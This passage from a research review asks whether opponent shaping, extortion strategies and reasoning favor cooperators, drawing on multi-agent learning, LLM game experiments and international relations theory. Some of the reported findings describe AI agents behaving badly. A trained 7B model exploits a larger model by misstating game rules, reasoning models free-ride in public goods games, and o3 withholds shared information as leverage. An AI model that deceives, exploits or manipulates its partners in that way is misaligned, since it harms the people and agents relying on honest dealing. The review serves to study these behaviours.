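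Against this baseline, the project favors cooperators, as general adoption does, but by far less in absolute terms. Over 100 periods, general adoption is worth 100 to cooperators compared with never getting the capability, while getting it two periods sooner is worth 2.

The last two rows matter more for differential development. The capability is the same in both, but when it is brought forward, cooperators lose 4 if only exploiters can use the results early and gain 6 if only cooperators can. A researcher who publishes a method therefore needs to know who is ready to use it, which is a separate question from whether anyone should advance cooperative skill early, a point still in dispute.

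### The broad-competence hypothesis

Dafoe and colleagues proposed in 2020 that large increases in cooperative competence tend to improve welfare on balance if they are "broadly distributed". They call this the Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial, and support it with two theoretical arguments and one historical argument.

By definition, greater cooperation benefits the parties who cooperate. It can harm outsiders, as when criminals learn to work together better, but Dafoe and colleagues think the direct benefits will often outweigh such harms if many people become more competent.

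Their other theoretical argument is that even if people pick up coercive skill along with cooperative skill, mutual gains in coercive skill should mostly cancel, just as the balance between two chess players barely changes when both train. Gains in cooperative skill, however, add up. People also have reason to help others become better cooperators, so cooperative skill may spread by itself.

A small model shows what the cancelling argument needs. Suppose an agent with some capability can take t from its partner, and two agents who both have it also gain m each by cooperating better. If only one has it, the owner gains t and the partner loses t. If both have it, each gains

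t − t + m = m.

When t is 2 and m is 1, each agent gains 1 if all agents adopt the capability. If only one adopts it, one agent gains 2 and the other loses 2, with nothing to cancel the transfer. The chess comparison likewise holds only if everyone trains, because a player who trains alone starts to win. The hypothesis also assumes general adoption, since it covers only broadly distributed gains.

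Dafoe and colleagues say that the cancelling argument works best for coercion that only moves wealth from one agent to another. If coercion also destroys something, the victim loses more than the attacker takes. If the victim loses d, general adoption gives each agent m + t − d, so both end up 1 worse off when d is 4.

They answer that destructive capabilities often cancel out because each side deters the other. Their example is nuclear weapons, whose owners have been much less aggressive towards one another. In the model, if fear of retaliation prevents three quarters of the attacks, the net harm from coercion falls from 2 to 0.5 and each agent gains 0.5 overall. But deterrence requires both sides to have the weapon. The only country to use nuclear weapons in war did so in 1945, when no other country had any.

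The historical argument is that larger cooperative structures have tended to be more effective than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones. Single cells gave way to multicellular organisms, and tribes to cities and then to states. This is some evidence that cooperation succeeds, but weaker evidence that it is good for everyone, because a state can grow by conquering its neighbors. Dafoe and colleagues themselves suggest that competition between groups drove many of these transitions.

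They only hope that coercive gains will largely cancel, and they say that the argument from direct benefits depends on the social context and on which kind of competence increases. They leave open when exclusion or greater coercive skill would outweigh the benefits. They also leave open whether the answer depends on how power and competence are distributed, though the adoption table suggests that it does.

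The point about helping others to cooperate has a weakness too, because a trading partner can turn most dual-use skills against whoever taught them.

### Agents that shape how others learn

Experiments on opponent shaping have measured payoffs both when only one player uses it and when all players do. An ordinary learning agent, called a naive learner, adjusts its strategy to get more reward and treats the other player as a fixed part of its environment. An opponent shaper takes the other player's learning into account and acts partly to steer it.

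*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a shaper called M-FOS, which plays a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a learning opponent. After each episode, the opponent updates its strategy by its usual rule, and M-FOS sees both players' latest strategies and chooses its own next one. M-FOS learns to maximize its total reward over 100 of these updates, so it can accept a low reward in one episode if the opponent's resulting update leads to higher rewards later.

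In this version of the game, each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 0, and the cooperator gets −3. Two naive learners averaged −1.98 each, which is close to constant defection. M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. Two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 each, which is close to constant cooperation.

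A player therefore gains 1.47 by becoming the only shaper, 0.97 if both players become shapers, and 1.13 by becoming a shaper when the other already is one. Each does better as a shaper whatever the other is, just as each side did better by adopting in the invented table. But these agents are all self-interested, so the results can't show whether shaping favors cooperators as a kind of agent. They show that the same agent can exploit a simpler learner and cooperate with another shaper.

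M-FOS first played tit-for-tat, copying the opponent's last move, until the naive learner had become fairly cooperative. It then alternated between extortion and defection. The learner adjusted too slowly to find a good reply, so it did worse than if it had always defected.

Even this exploitation raised the pair's combined payoff, from −3.96 for two naive learners to −2.65. A researcher who measured only total welfare would count one-sided adoption as an improvement. It's also uncertain whether the victim ends up worse off than before. When Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with a genetic algorithm instead of their other method, the shaper got −0.745 and the naive learner got −1.69, which is better than the average of −1.98 that two naive learners get against each other. There is stronger evidence that the shaper does better than the learner.

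Lu and colleagues also tested LOLA, an older shaping method that looks only a short way ahead and assumes the other player is a naive learner. They compared the methods in the Chicken Game too, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, each gets −100. The table shows average payoffs.

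| Game and shaping method | Neither shapes (each) | One shapes (shaper, learner) | Both shape (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, M-FOS | −1.98 | −0.51, −2.14 | −1.01 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA | −1.98 | −1.30, −1.52 | −1.09 |
| Chicken Game, M-FOS | 0.00 | 0.97, −1.03 | −0.01 |
| Chicken Game, LOLA | 0.00 | 0.94, −0.97 | −85.96 |

In the Chicken Game with M-FOS, the cancelling argument holds almost exactly. A lone shaper bullies the learner into swerving, while two shapers end up about where two naive learners do. The argument fails badly with LOLA, because each agent drives straight ahead to teach the other to swerve, and neither learns to. Incompatible commitments can clash in a similar way. A player facing a LOLA agent loses 0.97 by remaining a naive learner and 85.96 by adopting LOLA, so the claim that each side adopts whatever the other does is false here.

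In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, one-sided adoption of LOLA helps both players. The naive learner's score rises from −1.98 to −1.52 because the LOLA player leads it to cooperate more and exploits that cooperation less.

General adoption must also mean more than everyone having some version of a capability. The M-FOS agent trained with the genetic algorithm scored −0.73 against LOLA's −2.09 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both agents were shapers, but the outcome looked like one-sided adoption. An M-FOS agent trained with the other method scored −1.03 against LOLA's −1.02, so even a small difference in how developers train a system may determine whether two agents do about equally well.

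### Why equals cooperate

Two shapers don't automatically cooperate. Lu and colleagues first trained each M-FOS agent against naive learners, then gradually replaced those learners with other M-FOS agents, because they expected simple joint training to be unstable and sensitive to its starting point. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) likewise distinguishes training against naive learners, which commonly leads to exploitation, from training two shapers against each other, which leads to reciprocity.

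Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) have since traced the steps between the two in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained small neural networks on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They first trained an agent against thousands of random simple strategies, until it could identify its opponent within a single game and play the best response. They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen agent by making cooperation on unfair terms its best response.

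Finally, two extortionists played each other. Each tried to push the other into cooperating, each gave way a little, and further training reinforced the change until both cooperated. On this account, exploitation and cooperation both arise because an agent that adapts to others can be pushed. If only one agent pushes, it takes most of the gains, but if both push, they end up sharing them.

Weis and colleagues also trained agents in a mixed group, where half of an agent's games were against other learners and half against random strategies, and these agents learned to cooperate too. The agents ended up defecting when the team removed the random strategies, and also when it kept them but told each agent at the start of a game what kind of opponent it faced. Agents with this information had no need to adapt during play, so their opponents couldn't push them towards cooperation, and all of them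 ended up worse off than without it.

Under one of the two training methods, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, pairs of extortionists at first moved towards cooperation, but some later went back to defecting.

### Can one-sided adoption be made safe?

In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024), Zhou, Hong and Kao objected to shapers that cooperate with their equals but exploit agents with simpler learning rules or less computing power. They warned that this exploitation could widen existing gaps in resources and built an alternative called the Reciprocator.

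A Reciprocator keeps a running balance of how much the other player's actions have helped or hurt it, minus what it has done in return. Besides its ordinary payoff, it gets a reward equal to this balance multiplied by the effect of its current action on the other player. This reward is positive when it helps a player that has helped it or hurts one that has hurt it. The other player then learns that helping the Reciprocator raises its own payoff.

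With the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as in the M-FOS experiments, a Reciprocator averaged −1.03 against a naive learner, which got −1.06. Two Reciprocators got −1.06 each, and two naive learners get −1.98 each. Compared with two naive learners, a lone Reciprocator gains 0.95 and its partner gains 0.92, while two Reciprocators gain 0.92 each, so the choice between these two baselines hardly matters for this design.

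But the extra reward changes the agent's objective, so the result is partly about propensity. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that when both players receive such a reward, they are arguably no longer in the same dilemma. They reply that the reward encourages reciprocity rather than rewarding cooperation for its own sake. That is true, but a developer who cares only about winning could leave the reward out.

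Such a developer would prefer M-FOS. In Zhou and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS scored −0.65 against a naive learner, −0.98 against a Reciprocator and −1.01 against another M-FOS agent. The Reciprocator scored −1.03, −1.06 and −1.06 against the same opponents. The Reciprocator resists exploitation well, since it loses to M-FOS by only a small margin, but M-FOS scores higher against every opponent. Self-interested buyers would therefore probably not choose the safer design unless customers or regulators asked for it.

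Zhou and colleagues also dispute what M-FOS does in the Coin Game, where two players collect colored coins on a grid and taking the other player's coin lowers that player's score. Lu and colleagues reported a score of 44.26 for M-FOS against −24.62 for an ordinary learner, and said that M-FOS had shaped the learner into picking up more of its own coins. According to Zhou and colleagues, M-FOS instead used the head start from its earlier training to grab coins before the learner could reach them. If they are right, part of the measured benefit of being the only player with M-FOS came from that earlier training rather than from shaping.

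### Shaping among language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether a language model could do the same. Two copies of a small open model, gemma-2-2b-it, played 20-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against each other. One copy updated after every game. The other, the shaper, saw a running tally of past outcomes and updated only after five games, so that it learned from its effect on its opponent.

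Two naive learners averaged 1 per round, the payoff for mutual defection. The shaper averaged 3.96, while its opponent averaged 0.10. Opponents that began by cooperating about a quarter of the time did barely better than those that began at three quarters. A separate check showed that the tally alone didn't produce the effect.

The team then changed the shaper's payoffs so that it gained most from mutual cooperation, but left its opponent's payoffs unchanged. The opponent's average rose from 1 to 2.86. When only one player had the shaping method, it could therefore greatly harm or greatly help the other, depending on the shaper's payoffs. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by pursuing a stag together, but either can settle for a hare alone. Shaping raised both players' averages in this game from 1.30 to 3.96 without any change to the payoffs.

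These experiments paired shapers with naive learners, so they only test what happens when one side adopts shaping. They also used one small model that replied with a single word or letter. Shaping may be easier or harder between models that can talk to each other.

Language models can gain an advantage from unequal skill without learning during play. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports bargaining experiments in which more capable models created more value to share. A difference in capability between two models from the same provider shifted the division of that value by about 17 percentage points, and a difference of provider shifted it by 7 to 18 points. A general rise in capability could thus help everyone, while an uneven one moves money from some parties to others.

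*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two agents divide ten coins each round. One values each coin at 10 and the other at 1, but neither knows at first who values them more. They exchange messages and then claim coins. If they are honest and give every coin to the agent who values it more, each averages 50 per round in the long run. If both claim everything, they split the coins evenly and average 27.5.

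Ordinary reinforcement learning made every model trained in the study greedy. Advantage Alignment, a shaping method used next, adds a term to the training update. The term reinforces actions that also benefit the other player when the agent has been doing well lately, and discourages them when the agent has been doing badly, so the agent learns to return favors and punish greed.

| Pair of agents in Trust-and-Split | Average payoffs |
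|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 each |

Here one-sided adoption leaves the adopter 1.3 worse off and its greedy partner 2.5 better off, while general adoption leaves each player 14.1 better off. An agent surrounded by greedy ones therefore has no reason to switch. If agents meet at random and have stopped learning, these averages imply that an Advantage Alignment agent would do better than a greedy one only once about a tenth of the population had switched. A funder who judged the method by its value to a sole adopter would reject it, even though everyone would do far better if all agents used it.

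Individual runs varied a good deal from the averages. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and when Piche and colleagues tried the method on a model from another family, all three runs broke down. The trained agents also took some advantage of partners that cooperated unconditionally, averaging 44.9 to their partners' 37.1.

A small model can learn to exploit a much larger one. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B running with low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model had started to exploit the larger one, sometimes by misstating the rules that determined who valued the coins more. The larger model accepted the false claims. A stronger model, or the same one with more time to reason, might have caught them.

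In another experiment, a new agent trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent couldn't find a way to exploit it and learned to cooperate. The sole adopter's loss of 1.3 may therefore be temporary if its partners can still learn.

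## Must cooperators gain outright, or only gain on exploiters?

People who agree on the baseline and every payoff can still disagree about whether cooperators have done well. Let c and e be the average payoffs of cooperators and exploiters before a capability arrives, and c′ and e′ the averages afterwards. At least four tests fit the ordinary meaning of "favors cooperators".

| Test | Condition | In words |
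|---|---|---|
| Absolute | c′ > c | Cooperators get more than they did |
| Relative | c′ − e′ > c − e | The gap moves in cooperators' favor |
| Proportional | c′ / c > e′ / e | Cooperators grow by a larger percentage |
| Ranking | c′ > e′ | Cooperators end up ahead |

"Cooperators gain more than exploiters" is already the relative test. Rearranging its condition gives c′ − c > e′ − e, which is the inequality G(cooperators) > G(exploiters) from the agent reading. This inequality can hold even if cooperators gain nothing.

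Suppose cooperators start with a payoff of 3 and exploiters with 4, as they did before anyone had the prediction skill. Three hypothetical capabilities change those payoffs as follows.

| Payoffs afterwards | Absolute | Relative | Proportional | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | Pass (+1) | Fail (+1 against +2) | Fail (33% against 50%) | Fail |
| 2.5 and 2 | Fail (−0.5) | Pass (−0.5 against −2) | Pass (−17% against −50%) | Pass |
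| 3.6 and 4.7 | Pass (+0.6) | Fail (+0.6 against +0.7) | Pass (20% against 17.5%) | Fail |

The capability that leads to 4 and 6 is a Pareto improvement, but it passes only the absolute test. The one that leads to 2.5 and 2 might be a talent for sabotage whose users lose 0.5 and whose targets lose 2. It fails the absolute test because it leaves everybody worse off, but it passes all the others.

Cooperators pass the proportional test if their share of the total has grown. With payoffs of 3.6 and 4.7, their share rises from 42.9% to 43.4%. This matters when the payoffs are resources that people can reinvest. If cooperators' payoffs kept growing by 20% per period and exploiters' by 17.5%, exploiters' lead would widen for some time, but cooperators would overtake them in the fourteenth period.

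But percentages only make sense if zero means "nothing". If both sides also receive a fixed income of 10, cooperators go from 13 to 13.6 (4.6%) and exploiters from 14 to 14.7 (5%), so the proportional test now favors exploiters instead of cooperators. The zero point in a Prisoner's Dilemma is arbitrary, so this test is a poor fit for game scores and a better fit for money or computing power. The relative test doesn't need a true zero, but it assumes that a point is worth the same to both sides. The absolute test needs neither assumption.

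A test that ranks cooperators against exploiters by final payoff depends heavily on where each group started. If a capability raises cooperators' payoff from 3 to 3.9 while exploiters stay at 4, cooperators receive the entire gain but still fail the test. They pass if their payoff falls from 5 to 3 while exploiters' payoff rises from 2 to 2.9, because they remain slightly ahead.

### Extortion that leaves the victim better off

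In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one player can raise the other's payoff while taking most of the benefit. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player who remembers only the previous round can enforce a fixed relation between the two scores, whatever the opponent does. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an extortioner who averages x against a victim who averages y can enforce

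x − 1 = χ(y − 1).

The 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. When χ is 3, the extortioner's surplus over 1 is always three times the victim's.

In one strategy that achieves this, the extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated in the previous round, 1/2 if only the extortioner did, and 7/26 if only the victim did. The extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection.

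Suppose the victim always cooperates, and let a be the share of rounds in which the extortioner does too. In the long run,

a = (11/13)a + (7/26)(1 − a),

which gives a = 7/11. The victim gets 3 in those rounds and 0 in the rest, for an average of 1.91. The extortioner gets 3 in seven rounds out of eleven and 5 in the other four, for an average of 3.73. Their surpluses over 1 are 0.91 and 2.73, as the rule requires.

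This is the best the victim can do against that strategy. Constant defection would lower both players' scores to 1, and a longer memory wouldn't help, because Press and Dyson prove that some strategy with a one-round memory would produce the same results. The victim passes only the absolute test when compared with mutual defection, and none of the four tests when compared with mutual cooperation, where each player gets 3.

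An extortioner can also benefit from its victim's ability to learn. Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner with a factor of 5 against a victim that learned by making small changes to its strategy that raised its own score. All ten runs they plotted ended with scores of 1.59 for the victim and 3.94 for the extortioner. If the two began at mutual defection, where each scores 1, the victim would gain 0.59 by learning and the extortioner would gain 2.94 without learning.

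A victim that understands it is being extorted can refuse to cooperate until the extortioner offers better terms. At an extortion factor of 3, refusal lowers the victim's payoff by 0.91 per round and the extortioner's by 2.73. While it lasts, refusal therefore fails the absolute test but passes the relative one. Press and Dyson compare this to the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes a division and the other can reject it at a cost to both. They add that refusal is futile if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and won't respond.

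The result appears in an experiment as well as in the algebra. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, had people play many rounds against computer programs and found that an extortionate program earned more than a generous one.

### Winning every match and dying out

Extortioners do badly against one another. Neither cooperates after mutual defection, so once it happens both keep defecting, and each averages 1 in the long run. A full cooperator gets 1.91 against the same extortioner. In a population of only these two types, extortioners earn more than cooperators when they make up less than four ninths of it.

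In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) give a more extreme example, using a related strategy that fixes the opponent's score. They set that score at 2 and matched the strategy against Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after 0 or 1. The table shows what the player in each row earns.

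| | Against the score-fixer | Against Pavlov |
|---|---|---|
| Score-fixer | 2 | 2.45 |
| Pavlov | 2 | 3 |

The score-fixer beats Pavlov in every match, by 2.45 to 2. But both strategies earn the same against the score-fixer, and Pavlov earns more against Pavlov than the score-fixer does, so Pavlov has the higher average in any mixture of the two. In Adami and Hintze's calculations, Pavlov drove the score-fixer to extinction from every starting mixture they tried, the opposite of what someone would have predicted by applying the ranking test to single matches.

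The score-fixer could survive if it were able to recognize its own kind. If it cooperates with copies of itself and plays its usual strategy against everyone else, it can displace constant defectors once it makes up more than 20% of the population. If the defectors also learn to recognize and cooperate with one another, it needs more than 69%. Gauthier's constrained maximizers rely on the same ability, so recognition helps whichever type has it. Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived, because rivals can evolve to imitate the signal.

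Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied generous strategies, which are almost the reverse of extortion. If the two players' scores fall short of the payoff for mutual cooperation, the generous player takes the larger shortfall. It can never finish ahead of its opponent, so it can never pass the ranking test in a match. Yet when they let strategies mutate and compete, populations spent more than 100 times as long near the most robust of these generous strategies as expected by chance.

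The exceptions were very small populations. If players are only slightly more likely to copy a strategy that scores better, a generous strategy in a population of N can resist every rival only when its own shortfall is at most

(2N − 1) / (N + 1)

times its opponent's. In a large population, a generous player can afford to lose almost twice as much as its opponent. With ten players the limit is 1.73, and with two it is 1, which leaves no room for generosity. When there is only one rival, every point conceded goes to the competition.

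*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, a 2012 paper, finds that extortion can't be the final outcome of evolution in a single population, although it can help cooperation emerge. Extortion does significantly better when the two players come from distinct populations, presumably because extortioners then no longer meet one another. If lenders deal only with borrowers, for example, an extortionate lender isn't hurt by how badly two such lenders would do against each other.

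Some strategies avoid the conflict between the tests. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes "friendly rivals", which cooperate with their own kind but never let an opponent finish ahead. These strategies remember three rounds, and one of them, CAPRI, resists replacement at any population size. So although a longer memory is useless against a fixed extortioner, it can help a cooperator survive among many kinds of player. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* reports a strategy with a two-round memory that outperforms a wide range of opponents in pairwise play and also raises social welfare when it enters a population. However, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that performed well across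 the different kinds of tournament.

### Do reasoning models free-ride?

Experiments with language models have similarly found that doing better than one's partners is not the same as doing well. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One test was a public goods game in which each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them all or contributes them all to a common pot. The pot doubles, and the players share it equally.

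A player who contributes 100 points gets back 50, and each of the other three players also gets 50. A player who free-rides by keeping the 100 points therefore ends up with 50 more than if they had contributed, and each of the others ends up with 50 less. Free-riding thus improves the player's position relative to each of the others by 100.

Li and Shirado ran each model 100 times in a single round of this game.

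| Developer | Contributions without reasoning | Contributions with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, same with extended thinking) | 99 | 93 |

Reasoning models contributed less in all four pairs, but the drop ranged from 6 to 98 contributions. The models in a pair may also differ in more than reasoning, a problem that testing GPT-4o alone avoids. When Li and Shirado made that model write out 15 reasoning steps before choosing, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%.

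They then put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four, in all five possible mixtures, and had each kind of group play ten rounds 100 times. Groups of only GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points, while groups of only o1 agents averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

The two models also changed each other's behavior. In groups with two of each, o1 contributed more as the game went on and GPT-4o contributed less, and cooperation fell from 57.5% in the first round to below 50%. If GPT-4o is the cooperator here, giving its partners the ability to reason lowers its earnings and leaves it earning less than they do. The reasoning agents also reduce the gains that their own earnings depend on.

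Li and Shirado didn't tell the models in advance that the game would repeat, and the prompt described future interaction as uncertain, so the results don't establish that reasoning makes models worse at cooperating. They may instead show that reasoning models were better at working out that free-riding earns more in a single round, and that GPT-4o contributed partly because it hadn't worked this out.

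In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), seven agents played 15 rounds and saw records of earlier ones. In each round they received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute, and the experiment multiplied the contributions by 1.6. Agents could also join an institution whose members got 20 more tokens to spend on rewards and punishments. A reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost 1 and took 3 from its target. If nobody in that institution punished, each agent earned 52 tokens per round when everyone contributed everything and 40 when everyone contributed nothing.

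| Model | Tokens contributed | Payoff per round | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 | 7% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 69% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 | 30% |

The best traditional models earned more than the reasoning models, but GPT-4o-mini, also a traditional model, earned less than o3-mini did at low effort. This is an exception to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' claim that traditional models consistently outperformed reasoning models. Contributions are also a poor guide to payoffs. At high effort, o3-mini contributed more than twice as much as o1-mini and still earned less, probably because its agents used punishments nearly as often as rewards, but the high-effort figures come from a single run. The table compares models rather than partners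 within a group, so it can't show whether free riders earned more than contributors.

Later work suggests that reasoning explains only part of the difference. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer explained more of this variation than its reasoning capability, size or generation did. Turning reasoning off doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout answered without explicit reasoning and always contributed to a public good when it saw no history of play, but only about 70% of the time when it saw the longest history.

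Newer reasoning models seem to respond to incentives rather than simply being greedy. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 gave more weight to a partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. The reasoning models also cooperated every time in a harmony game, where cooperating is in each player's own interest, while the non-reasoning models sometimes didn't. The harmony game result comes from only one run per model in each condition.

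A low group total needn't be a sign of exploitation. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied tasks in which agents lose nothing by sharing information. OpenAI's o3 often treated information as leverage anyway and called one item "a great bargaining chip". GPT-4.1-mini rarely withheld anything on purpose, but its groups still did poorly because it wasn't competent enough at the task.

Even among real defectors, a player's lead over its partner is a poor measure of how many points either gets. Affonso found that GPT-5 Nano almost always defected, whereas Gemini 3 Pro often cooperated through nine rounds of a ten-round game and then always defected in the last. If idealized versions of both played ten rounds against tit-for-tat, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the constant defector would get 14 points and its partner 9, while the last-round defector would get 32 and its partner 27. Each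 defector would finish 5 points ahead, but both players in the second match would score 18 points more than their counterparts in the first.

### When a rival's gain is a threat

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether states should mind that a partner gains more than they do. Realists, who emphasize that no higher authority protects states from one another, claim that this fear often prevents cooperation. Grieco (1988), in *Realist Theory and the Problem of International Cooperation*, built the concern into an amended Prisoner's Dilemma. In Grieco's formula, a state's utility is

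own payoff − k × (partner's payoff − own payoff),

where k measures how much the state minds a gap. When k is 0, only the absolute test matters. As k grows, the formula approaches the relative test.

The formula shows how much the cooperators in the invented cases would have to care about exploiters' gains for the verdict to change.

| Payoffs afterwards | Change in cooperators' utility | Cooperators welcome it if |
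|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 1 − k | k is below 1 |
| 2.5 and 2 | −0.5 + 1.5k | k is above 1/3 |
| 3.6 and 4.7 | 0.6 − 0.1k | k is below 6 |

A cooperator with a k of 0.5 would welcome all three, even the one that makes everybody poorer, so the source of k matters. It could be envy, but a cooperator who cares only about its own payoff can also have reason to fear a gap. Suppose each point of an exploiter's lead lets it take h points from the cooperator in the next period, and δ again measures patience. The expected loss per point of the gap is δh, so k = δh. With δ at 0.9, the cooperator should turn down the move to 4 and 6 only if each point of lead lets the exploiter take more than 1.11 points later.

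Roughly, states in Robert Powell's model of relative gains want only to do well themselves, but they worry about a partner's lead when the partner could profitably use it in a war. If war is expensive enough, that worry fades and cooperation becomes possible again. The same reasoning applies to exploiters who can use their profits to fund later threats, lawsuits or cyberattacks, but much less where courts or good defenses stop them.

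In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but argued that the effect weakens as the number of states grows. Suppose a deal gives one state 1 and its partner 2. If they are the only two states, the first falls 1 behind its rival. If there are ten states, the first state's nine rivals gain an average of 0.22, so it gains 0.78 more than they do on average. Stewart and Plotkin's limit on generosity loosens as the population grows for much the same reason.

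In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated how much the models had settled. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons for states to care about gaps in gains. His objection to Snidal has some force whenever one rival is far more dangerous than the rest, because an average over nine rivals then hides the danger from that one.

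Relative gains also matter when survival depends on success, even if players can't attack each other. In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, players compare average scores, and the further a player is behind another, the more likely it is to copy them. If we apply their rule with a selection strength of 1 and starting payoffs of 3 for cooperators and 4 for exploiters, a cooperator that compares itself with an exploiter copies it with probability 0.73. This probability rises to 0.88 at payoffs of 4 and 6, even though cooperators earn more than before, and falls to 0.38 at payoffs of 2.5 and 2, even though they earn less.

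A different survival rule can favor a different test. Adami and Hintze's simulations fill vacancies in proportion to scores, so each type's share of the total matters. When cooperators score 3.6 and exploiters 4.7, a cooperator is slightly more likely to switch under Stewart and Plotkin's rule than it was at the start (0.75 against 0.73). Under proportional replacement, with equal numbers of each type, cooperators would fill slightly more of the vacancies than at the start (43.4% against 42.9%). The relative test therefore suits a market where customers switch according to how far one supplier is ahead of another, while the proportional test suits one where firms grow by reinvesting their earnings.

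## Does the capability prevent failed bargains, or only change who wins them?

A cooperator who gains 1 from a new capability may have rescued a deal that would have collapsed, or may have taken 1 from the other party in a deal that would have happened anyway. These gains count the same under the absolute test. The transfer can even score higher under the relative test, because a rescued deal that benefits both sides equally does not change the gap between them.

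A different reading looks at bargaining failures, meaning negotiations that miss an agreement both sides would have preferred to what they got. If failed talks leave both sides with nothing, an agent's expected payoff is

surplus × chance of agreement × share.

The surplus is the total amount the two parties would gain from a deal. In the earlier example, the seller would accept 60 for the machine and the buyer would pay up to 100, so the surplus is 40. In the table, the surplus is an invented 10, and one negotiator gains a new skill.

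| Skill | Chance of agreement | Owner's share | Owner expects | Partner expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Finding terms that suit both sides | 90% | 50% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Pressing for a better price | 60% | 70% | 4.2 | 1.8 |

Both skills raise their owner's expected payoff. In the last row, the lower chance of agreement reduces each side's expected payoff by 0.5, and the larger share moves 1.2 from the partner to the owner, who ends up 0.7 ahead. With a 70% share, the owner stays ahead until the chance of agreement falls to 50%. A customer who cares only about its own payoff would therefore buy a negotiating agent even if it made almost 20 more negotiations in every hundred fail. If its partners buy the same agent, shares are equal again, half of all negotiations fail, and each side's expected payoff is 2.5.

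Language models already show a similar trade-off. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that in negotiations between peers, failed talks largely cancelled what agents gained by persuasion and coercion.

### Why bargains fail

Two sides sometimes miss a deal that would benefit both, and one reason is that each knows something the other doesn't. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a seller and a buyer who each know what an object is worth to them, but not what it is worth to the other. The seller has a reason to exaggerate its value, and the buyer has a reason to understate it. They proved that when the two ranges of possible values overlap, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the object more.

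The proof assumes that either side can refuse to take part, that no outsider subsidizes the trade, and that every value within each range is possible. The last assumption matters because if the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's can only be 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade.

Suppose instead that each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best possible procedure then produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. In one simple game that achieves this, both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. A seller with a value of 0.5 will ask for about 0.58, while a buyer with a value of 0.7 will offer only 0.55, so they miss a deal worth 0.2.

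In this game, 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but the two sides lose only 16% of the possible surplus because the failed trades are the ones with the least to gain. Counting failed trades would therefore greatly overestimate the damage.

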